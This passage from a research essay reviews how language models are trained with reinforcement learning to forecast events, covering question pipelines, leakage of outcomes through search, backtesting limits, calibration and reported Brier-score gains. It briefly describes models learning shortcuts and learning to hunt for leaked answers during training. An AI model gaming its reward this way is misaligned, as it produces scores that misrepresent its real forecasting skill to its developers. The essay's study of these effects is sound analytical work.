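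Lee and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from a simple simulation. Market prices are the better training target when there are few similar events, because a single outcome gives very little information. As the number of similar events grows, outcomes become the better target, because their noise averages out while the market's systematic mistakes remain. A model trained only on prices would also struggle to forecast better than the market.

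The number of similar events probably also affects what a model learns. Each of 52,000 outcomes can help correct a model's overconfidence, but only a handful involve how the Ukrainian parliament treats nominees, and the United States elects a president only once every four years. Noisy rewards should therefore teach broad habits much faster than detailed knowledge of a subject. This could count for or against the second premise, because broad habits include both the closer reading in the Harvard example and the mere hedging in the tariff example.

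### What pretraining already covers

It isn't obvious that training on 52,000 forecasts would add much, because a language model has already made trillions of predictions in its earlier training. When it trains on a news report about a vote in parliament, for example, it has to predict the name of the new prime minister, and a model that has learned how politics works should do this better.

Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has, on average, the same objective as pretraining. They reward the model with the log score, which pretraining also maximises for each token. The main difference is that their model writes out its reasoning before predicting, whereas in ordinary pretraining the model predicts the next token immediately.

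Forecasting questions also ask the model to predict something that was still uncertain at the forecast date. In ordinary text, the writer often knows the outcome already. A journalist reporting on a vote knows the result and often gives it in the headline, so the model may only have to copy the name. Most tokens are even easier to predict. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model is already nearly certain about the majority of them.

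### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

If forecasting helps because the model reasons before each prediction, developers can train it to do so on existing text, without waiting for events to happen. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to reason before predicting the next token of a text, and rewarded it when the prediction matched. Before this training, on the easiest of three sets of test tokens, the model was right 3% of the time when it reasoned and 42% when it answered directly. After training, it was right 45% of the time with reasoning. The training texts were 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, but the model also improved on exams covering many subjects.

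In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reward a model for predicting whole sentences. The model sees a text up to some point, reasons about what comes next and writes a sentence. A second model checks whether this sentence means the same as the opening of the real continuation, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a variant, the model sees the text on both sides of a gap and has to fill it in. The training text came from sources such as Wikipedia, research papers and online discussions, plus some selected mathematics questions.

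Both methods give full reward for naming the right continuation and nothing otherwise, so they don't train the model to state how likely it is to be right. The reward that Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use is closer to forecasting. It measures how much a piece of reasoning raises the probability of the token that actually follows:

reward = log P(next token | text, reasoning) − log P(next token | text)

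If the reasoning raises that probability from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The reward is the model's log score with reasoning minus that of a slightly older version without reasoning. It requires no judge and can be computed on any document.

The table shows some of the reported gains. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects, and GPQA consists of hard science questions.

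| Study | Model | Percentage correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MMLU-Pro 68.9 → 71.1, SuperGPQA 36.1 → 39.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro 59.7 → 64.8, GPQA-Diamond 31.3 → 39.4 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro 28.2 → 34.6, GPQA 25.3 → 28.3 |

The comparison by Hatamizadeh and colleagues is the most informative because they also trained a copy of the model on the same text with ordinary pretraining. That copy averaged 30.9% across all their benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for the original model and 36.0% for the one trained to reason. After identical further training, the gap narrowed, with the copy averaging 39.9% and the model trained to reason 42.5%. A 12-billion-parameter model gained much more at first, but after further training its lead on science questions depended on how the scores were averaged.

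These results indirectly support the second premise, since they show that rewarding predictions can improve a model at other tasks. But much of the text was mathematical and the benchmarks are exams, so the results don't show that predicting news would have the same effect.

For a developer who wants general reasoning, text has two practical advantages over events. It already contains the answers, and there is far more of it than anyone could use. Computing power is the limit, because the model has to write several pieces of reasoning for every token it trains on. Tian and colleagues describe the computing needed to do this over a large body of text as prohibitive. To reduce it, they limited the length of the reasoning and used ordinary pretraining for most tokens. Dong and colleagues skipped the easy tokens, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues used one random token from each document. Another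 option is to turn documents into questions with answers that a program can check. *Webscale-RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a set of 1.2 million such questions from more than nine fields, over twenty times as many as Chandak and colleagues had.

Forecasting events still has advantages over predicting text. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the model has to continue a lesson on vectors after the words "we can go over some". It reasons about whether textbooks usually use "examples", "steps" or "methods" at that point, not about vectors. A forecaster gets no reward for guessing an author's phrasing. It also cannot have memorised an outcome from after its knowledge cutoff, whereas a passage of web text may well have been in its pretraining data. And it has to weigh incomplete evidence over days or weeks and say how confident it is.

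Forecasting may add less to a model that has already had the other kinds of training, because the benefits can overlap. In a study by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model started at 20.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on text raised this to 27.2%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised it to 27.6%. Doing both raised it to 29.9%, a gain of 9.3 percentage points, while the two separate gains add up to 13.6. If forecasting overlaps with existing training in the same way, experiments on models that have had little other reinforcement learning would exaggerate what it adds to a leading model. None of these studies compared training on events with training on text or mathematics using the same model and the same computing power.

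## Where do the questions come from, and how long do answers take?

Training a model to forecast takes tens of thousands of resolved questions, because one outcome reveals little about which forecast was best. Developers can collect questions from websites where people forecast for fun or money, or have a language model write them from the news. Writing questions from the news has largely ended the shortage of questions about the next few weeks, but questions about the next few years remain scarce because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known.

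### Questions that people write

Most early work used questions from sites such as Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold. Chandak and colleagues give three reasons to look elsewhere. People write too few questions. Most have a yes/no answer, which even bad reasoning gets right about half the time. Each site also covers whatever its users like to forecast. All of them have many questions about US politics, and Polymarket also has many about cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus about technology and Kalshi about sport.

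*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Manifold resolved at most a few thousand questions a month in late 2024, and that many were private matters, such as whether the user would lift weights that day. Researchers often screen these out by requiring a minimum number of forecasters, but more than half of each month's questions had fewer than 12. The requirement also removes sensible questions that attracted little interest, particularly those that resolve quickly. Even Metaculus, which curates its questions professionally, cancels about 8% of them because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch.

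Public databases supply more questions without adding much variety. In one breakdown of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, and all of those follow one of two templates, such as whether a country will see more events of some type in the next 30 days than its average over the past year.

### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including CNN, *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions from each article, and a second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked and edited them.

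| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Keep only valid questions | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove hints that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Keep questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

A valid question had to be based entirely on its article, be about the future and have one clear answer by the publication date. Sixty percent of questions failed, most often because the article didn't settle the question.

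More than 40% of the surviving questions contained the answer word for word, although DeepSeek-v3's instructions were to avoid this. Llama-4-Maverick eliminated about 90% of these cases by replacing the revealing details with vaguer ones or rejecting the question, and a text search caught the rest.

The next filter removed questions with numerical answers, which were more than half of those remaining. It removed them because of their format, so a developer with a good way to score numerical forecasts could get over twice as many questions from the same articles.

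Chandak and colleagues tested whether the cleaning mattered by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 raw questions made the model worse at forecasting. They suspect that it learned shortcuts, such as picking the answer out of the question. Training on 30,000 questions with only the hints removed made the model better. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more, in a third of the training steps, which suggests that the number of questions is a poor measure of supply.

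Chandak and colleagues checked the final set by giving a larger model each question with its source article, and the model found the recorded answer 95% of the time. The dates are less reliable than the answers. Newspapers sometimes report an event weeks after it became public, so older articles in the archive may contain the outcome. For the test questions, the researchers had a model with web search find the earliest date the answer was available, and this check removed at least a fifth of the questions. They skipped it for the training questions because of the cost, so training on some of those probably still rewards the model for looking up the answer.

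News also covers what happened much more than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues give an example from questions that Hui Dai and colleagues generated from news: whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask this beforehand, so a model can guess that the answer is yes. To measure such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on these questions without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance. Using better instructions and a newer model to write the questions reduced this to 55%.

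Chandak and colleagues avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking for a name instead of a yes or no, but their questions still cover only events that a journalist thought worth reporting. If a company closes in early 2025, for example, no article will report its third-quarter revenue, so the pipeline will never produce a question about it. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked for that figure, and the correct answer would have been zero.

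The format of the questions also matters. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve their model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 of those to the final training set. This counts somewhat against the second premise of the worry, since a better grasp of the world should help with both formats. *FutureWorld* reports a more encouraging result in the other direction. After training on yes/no questions, three models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical ones.

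### How outcomes leak into the evidence

The model usually reads some news before it forecasts, and that news can reveal the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens with ordinary search engines. They searched Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using a date filter that should have excluded everything from after the question opened. A language model then graded about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

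The leaks took several forms. A database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners kept adding launches through 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea had a sidebar with a headline about a launch in December 2023. A page with a "last updated" date of 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran revealed an answer because it ran to 2025 and listed no war.

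El Lahib and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes/no questions for which Google had returned a page that leaked the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.108 when it read the pages with the strongest leaks. Because the researchers chose only questions with leaks, the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Search results can reveal later events even if every page in them is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. Google's current ranking reflects what later became important, so an article's presence in the results is a hint. Deleting pages that contain later information doesn't solve this. Paleka and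 colleagues suggest using an older search model or a simple word-matching one, but either would probably also find less useful evidence.

A model's training data may include events after the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This could have been a guess, since by October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Alibaba has not published a cutoff for Qwen3, and the models most often give October 2023 or June 2024 when asked. The training questions of Chandak and colleagues start in January 2024, so Qwen3's original training data may already have included some of the answers.

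Leakage inflates a model's evaluation scores, and in training it can also teach the wrong skill. If a model does its own research and one search in eight finds the answer, training will reward those searches, and the model will learn to look for leaks.

Developers have three main defences. One is a frozen archive. Chandak and colleagues use the news collection of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web every month. This collection has gaps because Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets no longer let Common Crawl collect their articles.

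Another defence is to have a language model read each search result and remove anything from after the forecast date. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 10,000, 1.37% of results still leaked later information after such filtering. That rate is low, but a forecaster may read many results. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one among 50 results would be 1 − 0.9863⁵⁰, or about 50%. In practice leaks probably cluster, and many reveal facts irrelevant to the question.

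The most complete defence is an environment that developers can replay. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. At each forecast date, a model can search the archive, open articles and run code, but the search tool returns nothing from a later day. The environment hides the outcome from the model and uses it to score the forecast immediately. Training events run from June 2025 to February 2026 and test events from March to May 2026, with no event in both periods. Every model therefore gets the same evidence on the same dates, even one released years later, though a later model may already know the outcomes. *FutureSim*, another replayable environment, gives models the news from January to March 2026 in chronological order.

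As a first test of training, Ye, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts. Its Brier score on the test events, with errors summed over all options, fell from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, so most of the gain came from no longer doing worse than that. The model copied examples and received no reward based on outcomes, so this was not forecasting training in the sense used here.

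### How far backtesting can reach

If a model's training text ends on 1 December 2025 and its developer begins forecasting training on 1 December 2026, a backtesting question has to open and resolve between those dates.

| Time from forecast to outcome | Possible forecast dates |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 December 2025 to 1 November 2026 |
| 6 months | 1 December 2025 to 1 June 2026 |
| 12 months | 1 December 2025 only |
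| 5 years | None: the first outcome arrives on 1 December 2030 |

To train on five-year forecasts in December 2026, the developer would need a model whose training text ended by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Lee and colleagues point out that an older model is less capable and knows less about recent trends. Even the 12-month forecasts are less useful than they seem, because they all cover the same year. A model that trains on economic indicators during a boom may learn to expect growth, and would then do badly in a recession.

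Using questions with distant deadlines that resolved early is a flawed way to extend the window, because the early resolution can reveal the answer. One question in Halawi and colleagues' dataset asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. It could resolve early only if the answer was yes, since a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. A model that realises it is in a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset consisted of questions that had resolved early in this way. They recommend using a question only if the developer could already have confirmed every possible answer, which excludes all five-year questions from the example above.

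The window has also been narrowing. Paleka and colleagues showed in 2025 that knowledge cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and developers were replacing models sooner. If developers start updating a model's knowledge continuously, backtesting may become impossible.

Training also moves the cutoff. If the developer in the example trains on questions in date order, the model has already learned some of what happened up to August by the time it reaches a question that resolves in September 2026. It therefore practices only short forecasts. Random order causes a different problem, because a question about who won an election can reveal who won the primaries. Chandak and colleagues compared the two orders and found no notable difference, perhaps because their questions cover many unrelated events.

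In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden divides forecasting into three ranges according to the data available for training. For short-range questions, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report, AI systems can write, answer and resolve as many questions as developers want. He expects models trained on these to learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words. For forecasts of 1 to 12 months, he thinks there will be too little data to learn such rules, but enough to find out which kinds of reasoning work best and teach those. For forecasts of more than a year, he expects no outcomes to train on. Developers would have to rely on human feedback and use the 1-to-12-month questions to find out which arguments to trust. The lessons would therefore have to be understandable to people, such as how often arguments from analogy turn out to be right.

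### Shortening the wait

*FutureWorld* shows how well training works with questions that are answered quickly. The system draws yes/no questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 a day after balancing the topics. The questions are about events that should resolve the next day, such as the high temperature in Dallas. At 20:00, a model researches each question on the live web and makes a forecast. The answers can't leak because the events haven't happened yet. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the Brier scores and updates the model.

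After eight days, all three models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on the same 500 questions. However, the system discarded about 36% of questions because it could not find an outcome at the scheduled time. If that rate held throughout, they learned from only about 2,600 events. The models could also look up prediction-market prices during their research, so some of the improvement may come from learning to copy the market.

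The same loop would be hard to run with longer delays. If outcomes took a year, each reward would apply to an attempt by a year-old version of the model, which developers would probably have replaced by then. *FutureWorld* leaves longer delays to future work.

Another approach, which *ALPHABET* also uses, is to have a model forecast the same event on several dates. Forecast-Dojo sets the number of dates at roughly the square root of the number of days available, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10, so an event with 25 available days gets 5 forecasts. This turns 1,568 events into 6,122 forecasts and gives the model practice in updating its forecasts as news arrives. But all the forecasts of one event share a single outcome, so ten of them provide much less information than forecasts of ten separate events. No forecast can cover a longer period than the event lasted.

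Developers could also score a forecast before the event resolves, by comparing it with a later forecast. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a spaceflight. Suppose that in December there is a 60% chance that a preliminary test in February will succeed. The flight itself has a 90% chance of success after a good test and 30% after a bad one. The right forecast in December is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

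In February, a well-informed market will move to 0.9 or 0.3. Over many such cases, these prices and the final outcomes both average 0.66, but the prices vary less than the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1. A developer could reward the model for a December forecast close to the February price, or to its own February forecast if there is no market.

In principle, this would allow training on five-year questions after one year. But the model would only learn to predict what forecasters will believe a year later, so if they are all wrong about the fifth year, it would learn their mistake. Lee and colleagues tested the idea in a simple simulation but did not train a language model with it.

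Forecasts about simulated worlds can be scored without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The program then plays out the game and scores the answer. The first version has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones from 11 games. *CivWorldBench* (2026) has since extended the method to 475 worlds.

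A simulator can also replay the same game many times from the same turn. If a civilisation loses its capital in 300 of 1,000 replays, the right forecast is close to 30%, and the developer can train on that number instead of a single noisy outcome, which should make learning much faster. The developer can even change one fact, such as a civilisation's form of government, and see what follows, which is impossible with an archive of real events.

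Unlike the real world, Freeciv has fixed rules and players that follow simple programs, so Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill in the game may not carry over to situations with adaptive, human-like opponents. They tested models but did not train any, so we still don't know whether training on such games improves forecasting.

Finnveden suggests getting real long-range outcomes by training a capable model without any text from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. A model whose training text ended in 2015 could make five-year forecasts that developers could score today. Researchers have begun to build such models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of chat models, each trained only on text from before a set date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with 7 billion parameters whose training text ends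 in that year. Little text from that period has been digitized, so these models will probably stay far behind current ones. They may be more useful for testing which arguments hold up over decades than for forecasting.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared telling a modern model to ignore what it knows with real ignorance, and found that the instruction doesn't work, although it would be much easier.

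### Whether short-range skill carries over to long range

Long-range strategic planning, one of the dangerous capabilities in the fourth premise, depends on forecasts over years, but almost all the training data covers days or weeks. Even the questions from Chandak and colleagues mostly train models to forecast one month ahead.

Some of what a model learns from short-range forecasts should still help with longer ones, since it has to judge which sources to trust and avoid overconfidence at any range. Chandak and colleagues also found that their training made forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent, by 44% on one type of measure and 19% on another. A consistent forecaster gives probabilities that fit together. For example, its probabilities that a candidate will and won't win add up to 100%. Models with more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, but consistency alone is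 a weak test, because a forecaster who always gave both outcomes 50% would also have probabilities that add up to 100%.

Other lessons from short-term questions could make long-term forecasts worse. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling in any given month. A model trained on one-month questions will be right 98% of the time if it predicts that the government will survive. Over five years, the chance that the government falls is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A model that has learned the monthly rate can calculate this, but one that has learned to always predict no change will be badly wrong. One-month questions barely distinguish the two models, because a forecast of 2% beats a forecast of zero by an average of only 0.0004 per question on the Brier score.

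In Freeciv, models with no forecasting training have trouble with long horizons. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes/no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, which is worse than answering 50% every time, and then fell to 0.264 at 210 turns. Errors on numerical questions grew almost fivefold between the shortest and longest horizons. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading was not the main cause.

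*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion analysis, examined a model's forecast ranges for civilisations' treasuries. At the two longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. Wars and changes of government can break a trend that has held for many turns, and a forecaster who confidently extends the trend will miss them.

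Developers could test, without waiting years, whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to longer-term ones. They could train a model only on questions that resolve within a month and score it on questions that took ten months to resolve, or train it on the first 30 turns of Freeciv forecasts and test it at 210. No published study seems to have done either.

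## How much better do trained models forecast?

Almost all published tests of forecasting training use questions that resolve within days, weeks or a few months. On these questions, training usually makes models more accurate. It has lowered Brier scores by an eighth to a third, and has made small models as accurate as much larger ones without it. Wherever researchers compared a trained model with a prediction market, the market was still more accurate.

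Whether this supports the second premise of the worry depends on how much of the gain is better judgment and how much is hedging.

### The main experiments

The table shows four experiments in which researchers scored the same model before and after training.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | Others on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
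| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | about 100,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | o1 0.202, market 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | Qwen3-235B 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | 230 events from Polymarket | 0.731 → 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.624 |
| Chai and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 680, without outcomes | 126 from Polymarket | 0.221 → 0.147 | GPT-5.5 0.205, human forecast 0.134 |

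Scores from different rows can't be compared directly. Ye and colleagues sum the errors over all possible outcomes, so their scores can reach 2. Yes/no questions also vary in difficulty. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions on which the Polymarket price was between 10% and 90%. The market scored 0.189 on these, compared with 0.151 on the questions in the first row.

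Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 such questions and tested it on 265 later ones. It scored 0.254, ahead of four leading commercial models, the closest of which was Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. All five would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. On the 104 questions with prices between 30% and 70%, the trained model's lead over Opus grew to 0.007. If two models' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, luck alone moves the difference between their average scores by about 0.01 over 104 questions, so this lead is still too small to show that the trained model forecasts better.

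The 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 did best when Turtel and colleagues combined seven of its forecasts for each question. Its lead over o1 was barely statistically significant. Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets, buying one share per question on whichever side was priced below the model's forecast and adding a cent for fees. The model would have made $52 on $433 of bets, compared with $39 for o1. The market was more accurate overall, but a bettor can still profit by being right more often than the price implies when the two disagree. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

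Mantic started from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. In the experiment on the Thinking Machines site, it trained the model on about 10,000 yes/no questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus rescales the log score so that answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. For comparison, answering 18.8% to every question, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3.

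Mantic's design may favour the trained model. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the months of the tournament. Learning how events turned out in the autumn could teach a model something about the spring, and the untrained models could not learn this way. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by asking all their test questions after the last training question had resolved. Levy did not separate the training and test periods in his thesis either. He regrets this, though he writes that in his later experience separating them makes no difference to the results.

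Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, taken from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times as large. It answered correctly more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, the trained model beat DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss-120b did much better than both.

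There is less evidence from live tournaments. Levy entered a trained version of DeepSeek V3.1 in Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*, reports a less favourable result from a tournament in September and October 2025. A system of several agents, built around a version of OpenAI's o4-mini fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, competed against simpler bots that used the ordinary o4-mini. It averaged 14.59 points on numerical questions, against 9.25 for the simpler bots, but −0.7 on yes/no questions, against 2.4, and it finished behind them overall. The sample was small and the bots differed in more than their training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of either the training or the multi-agent design.

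### How much is better calibration?

Some of these gains look large because the models forecast so badly before training. Qwen3-32B scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, almost the same as answering 50% every time. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731, where equal probabilities would have scored 0.771. Both models were given relevant news, so they presumably had useful information, but they lost most of the benefit by stating the wrong probabilities. A model like this can improve its score a great deal by adjusting its probabilities, without getting any better at telling which outcomes are more likely.

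By a rough calculation, better calibration accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement on the Metaculus questions. If a model's stated probabilities are off by the same amount g at every level of confidence, miscalibration adds g² to its Brier score. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues report that the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042. Miscalibration would then have contributed 0.2175² = 0.047 before training and 0.1042² = 0.011 afterwards, a difference of 0.036 out of a total improvement of 0.068. Real gaps are never equal at every level, so the true share could be quite different. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model only brought the Brier score to 0.239, so the gain did not come from smoothing out random variation.

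In one experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of the open-ended questions. On validation questions from *The Guardian*, the share of right answers rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the model's score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better). Under their scoring rule, a model that is right 19.3% of the time and states exactly that confidence in every answer earns 0.193² = 0.037. The model could therefore have made nearly half of the improvement by changing only its stated confidence. A flat confidence of 22.4% would have earned the trained model only 0.050, so it must also have stated higher confidence, on average, in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

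None of these studies seems to include a simple control that would show how much of the improvement is just recalibration. Researchers could take the untrained model's forecasts on old questions, fit a curve that maps its stated probabilities to how often the events happened, and use that curve to adjust its forecasts on the test questions. Any lead the trained model kept over these adjusted forecasts would have to come from something other than recalibration.

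### Better evidence or better use of it?

Ye and colleagues tested whether training had narrowed the information gap (missing evidence) or the reporting gap (wrong probabilities for the evidence found). They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before training and those it found afterwards, then gave each set to four models that could not search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, where lower is better.

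| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, from the articles that the trained model had found. This included models from other companies, so the articles were better in general, not just better suited to the model that chose them. But with the articles held fixed, replacing the untrained GLM with the trained one improved the score by about 0.06. When each version read the articles it had found, training improved the score by 0.074, and about four fifths of that came from better use of the evidence.

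The first column divides this further. With no articles, the trained model was already ahead by 0.035, and it gained another 0.025 by getting more out of the same articles. The 0.035 may reflect better habits in stating confidence, or knowledge of how different kinds of Polymarket question tend to resolve, since both the training and test questions came from Polymarket. Only the 0.025, a third of the total, looks clearly like better reasoning about evidence.

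The full systems, which could search and run code, improved by 0.105, compared with 0.074 for the readers. Some of that difference may come from the scoring. An answer that the program could not interpret got the worst possible score in the main test, but counted as equal probabilities in the reader test. A model that learns to finish with a valid answer therefore gains more in the main test. Afifi and colleagues saw this kind of improvement in their model, which submitted a forecast for 79% of questions before training and nearly all of them afterward.

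One transcript from Afifi and colleagues shows what better use of evidence can look like. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and the forecast date was 11 June. The trained model began at 15%, drifted down to 8%, then jumped to 75% after finding an April article about nuclear talks. It submitted 20% after a summary of the article showed that mediators were conducting the talks, because the question's rules required Trump to be physically present. Claude Opus 4.5, which also found that the talks were indirect, submitted 35%. No meeting took place. The trained model still made an obvious mistake in this transcript, writing for its first five steps as if the 2024 US election had not happened yet.

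Training on fixed evidence can make a model's research worse. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the recipe from Chandak and colleagues, supplying the articles in advance and letting the model search only at test time. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was better than the untrained model's on FutureX, a benchmark of questions collected from many websites (0.583 against 0.612), but worse on the Polymarket events (0.765 against 0.731). The comparison slightly disadvantages the recipe, which trains a model to give one answer and a confidence. To score that on questions with many options, Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

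A model can search less after training and still become better calibrated. In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question while calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They describe this as evidence discipline. However, the environment allowed at most three searches and the untrained model attempted more than that on average, so part of the drop in searches may just be the model learning the limit.

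### The plateau with fixed evidence

Levy's thesis suggests that training on fixed evidence soon stops improving forecasts. He gave models a few paragraphs of news, written in advance by another AI system, about each of 512 popular Polymarket questions, and rewarded forecasts close to the market price. He measured forecasts by the average log score they would earn if the market price were the true probability. Scores closer to zero are better.

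| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

After training, the larger models no longer had an advantage over the smallest. Levy concludes that the summaries had become the bottleneck, since a bigger model cannot use information that a summary leaves out. Some summaries were also wrong. One stated that Israel and Iran had broken a ceasefire before a deadline, and the trained model gave this a probability of 100% when the market price was below 1%.

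The numbers alone are weak evidence for this. Levy ran each size only twice, and both the best and the worst of the six runs came from the 7-billion-parameter model. The best possible score is also below zero. A model that copied a price of 10% would score −0.33, and one that copied a price of 50% would score −0.69. If the prices were moderately uncertain on average, a score of −0.3 may already be close to perfect agreement with the market, and then no model could have scored much higher, however much news it had.

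Other results support Levy's explanation more directly. When he supplied longer summaries, the small trained models improved somewhat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more, as one would expect if the short summaries had limited the stronger model. Mantic trained two versions of gpt-oss-120b, one with the company's prepared research and tools for constructing probability distributions and one without. The version with them gained 7 points before further training stopped helping. The version without them gained 3 points and never reached the other's starting level.

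*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* describes Levy's attempt to remove the limit by letting the model look things up during training. His "cached internet" is a set of tools that work like live ones but return only old material: news search, earlier versions of Wikipedia pages, archived copies of websites, and financial and search-trend data cut off at the forecast date. He used these tools to train DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, on real outcomes. On 100 questions from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, the model overtook large commercial models after a few thousand dollars of training and was still improving. Training with as few as three tool calls per question carried over to tests with ten.

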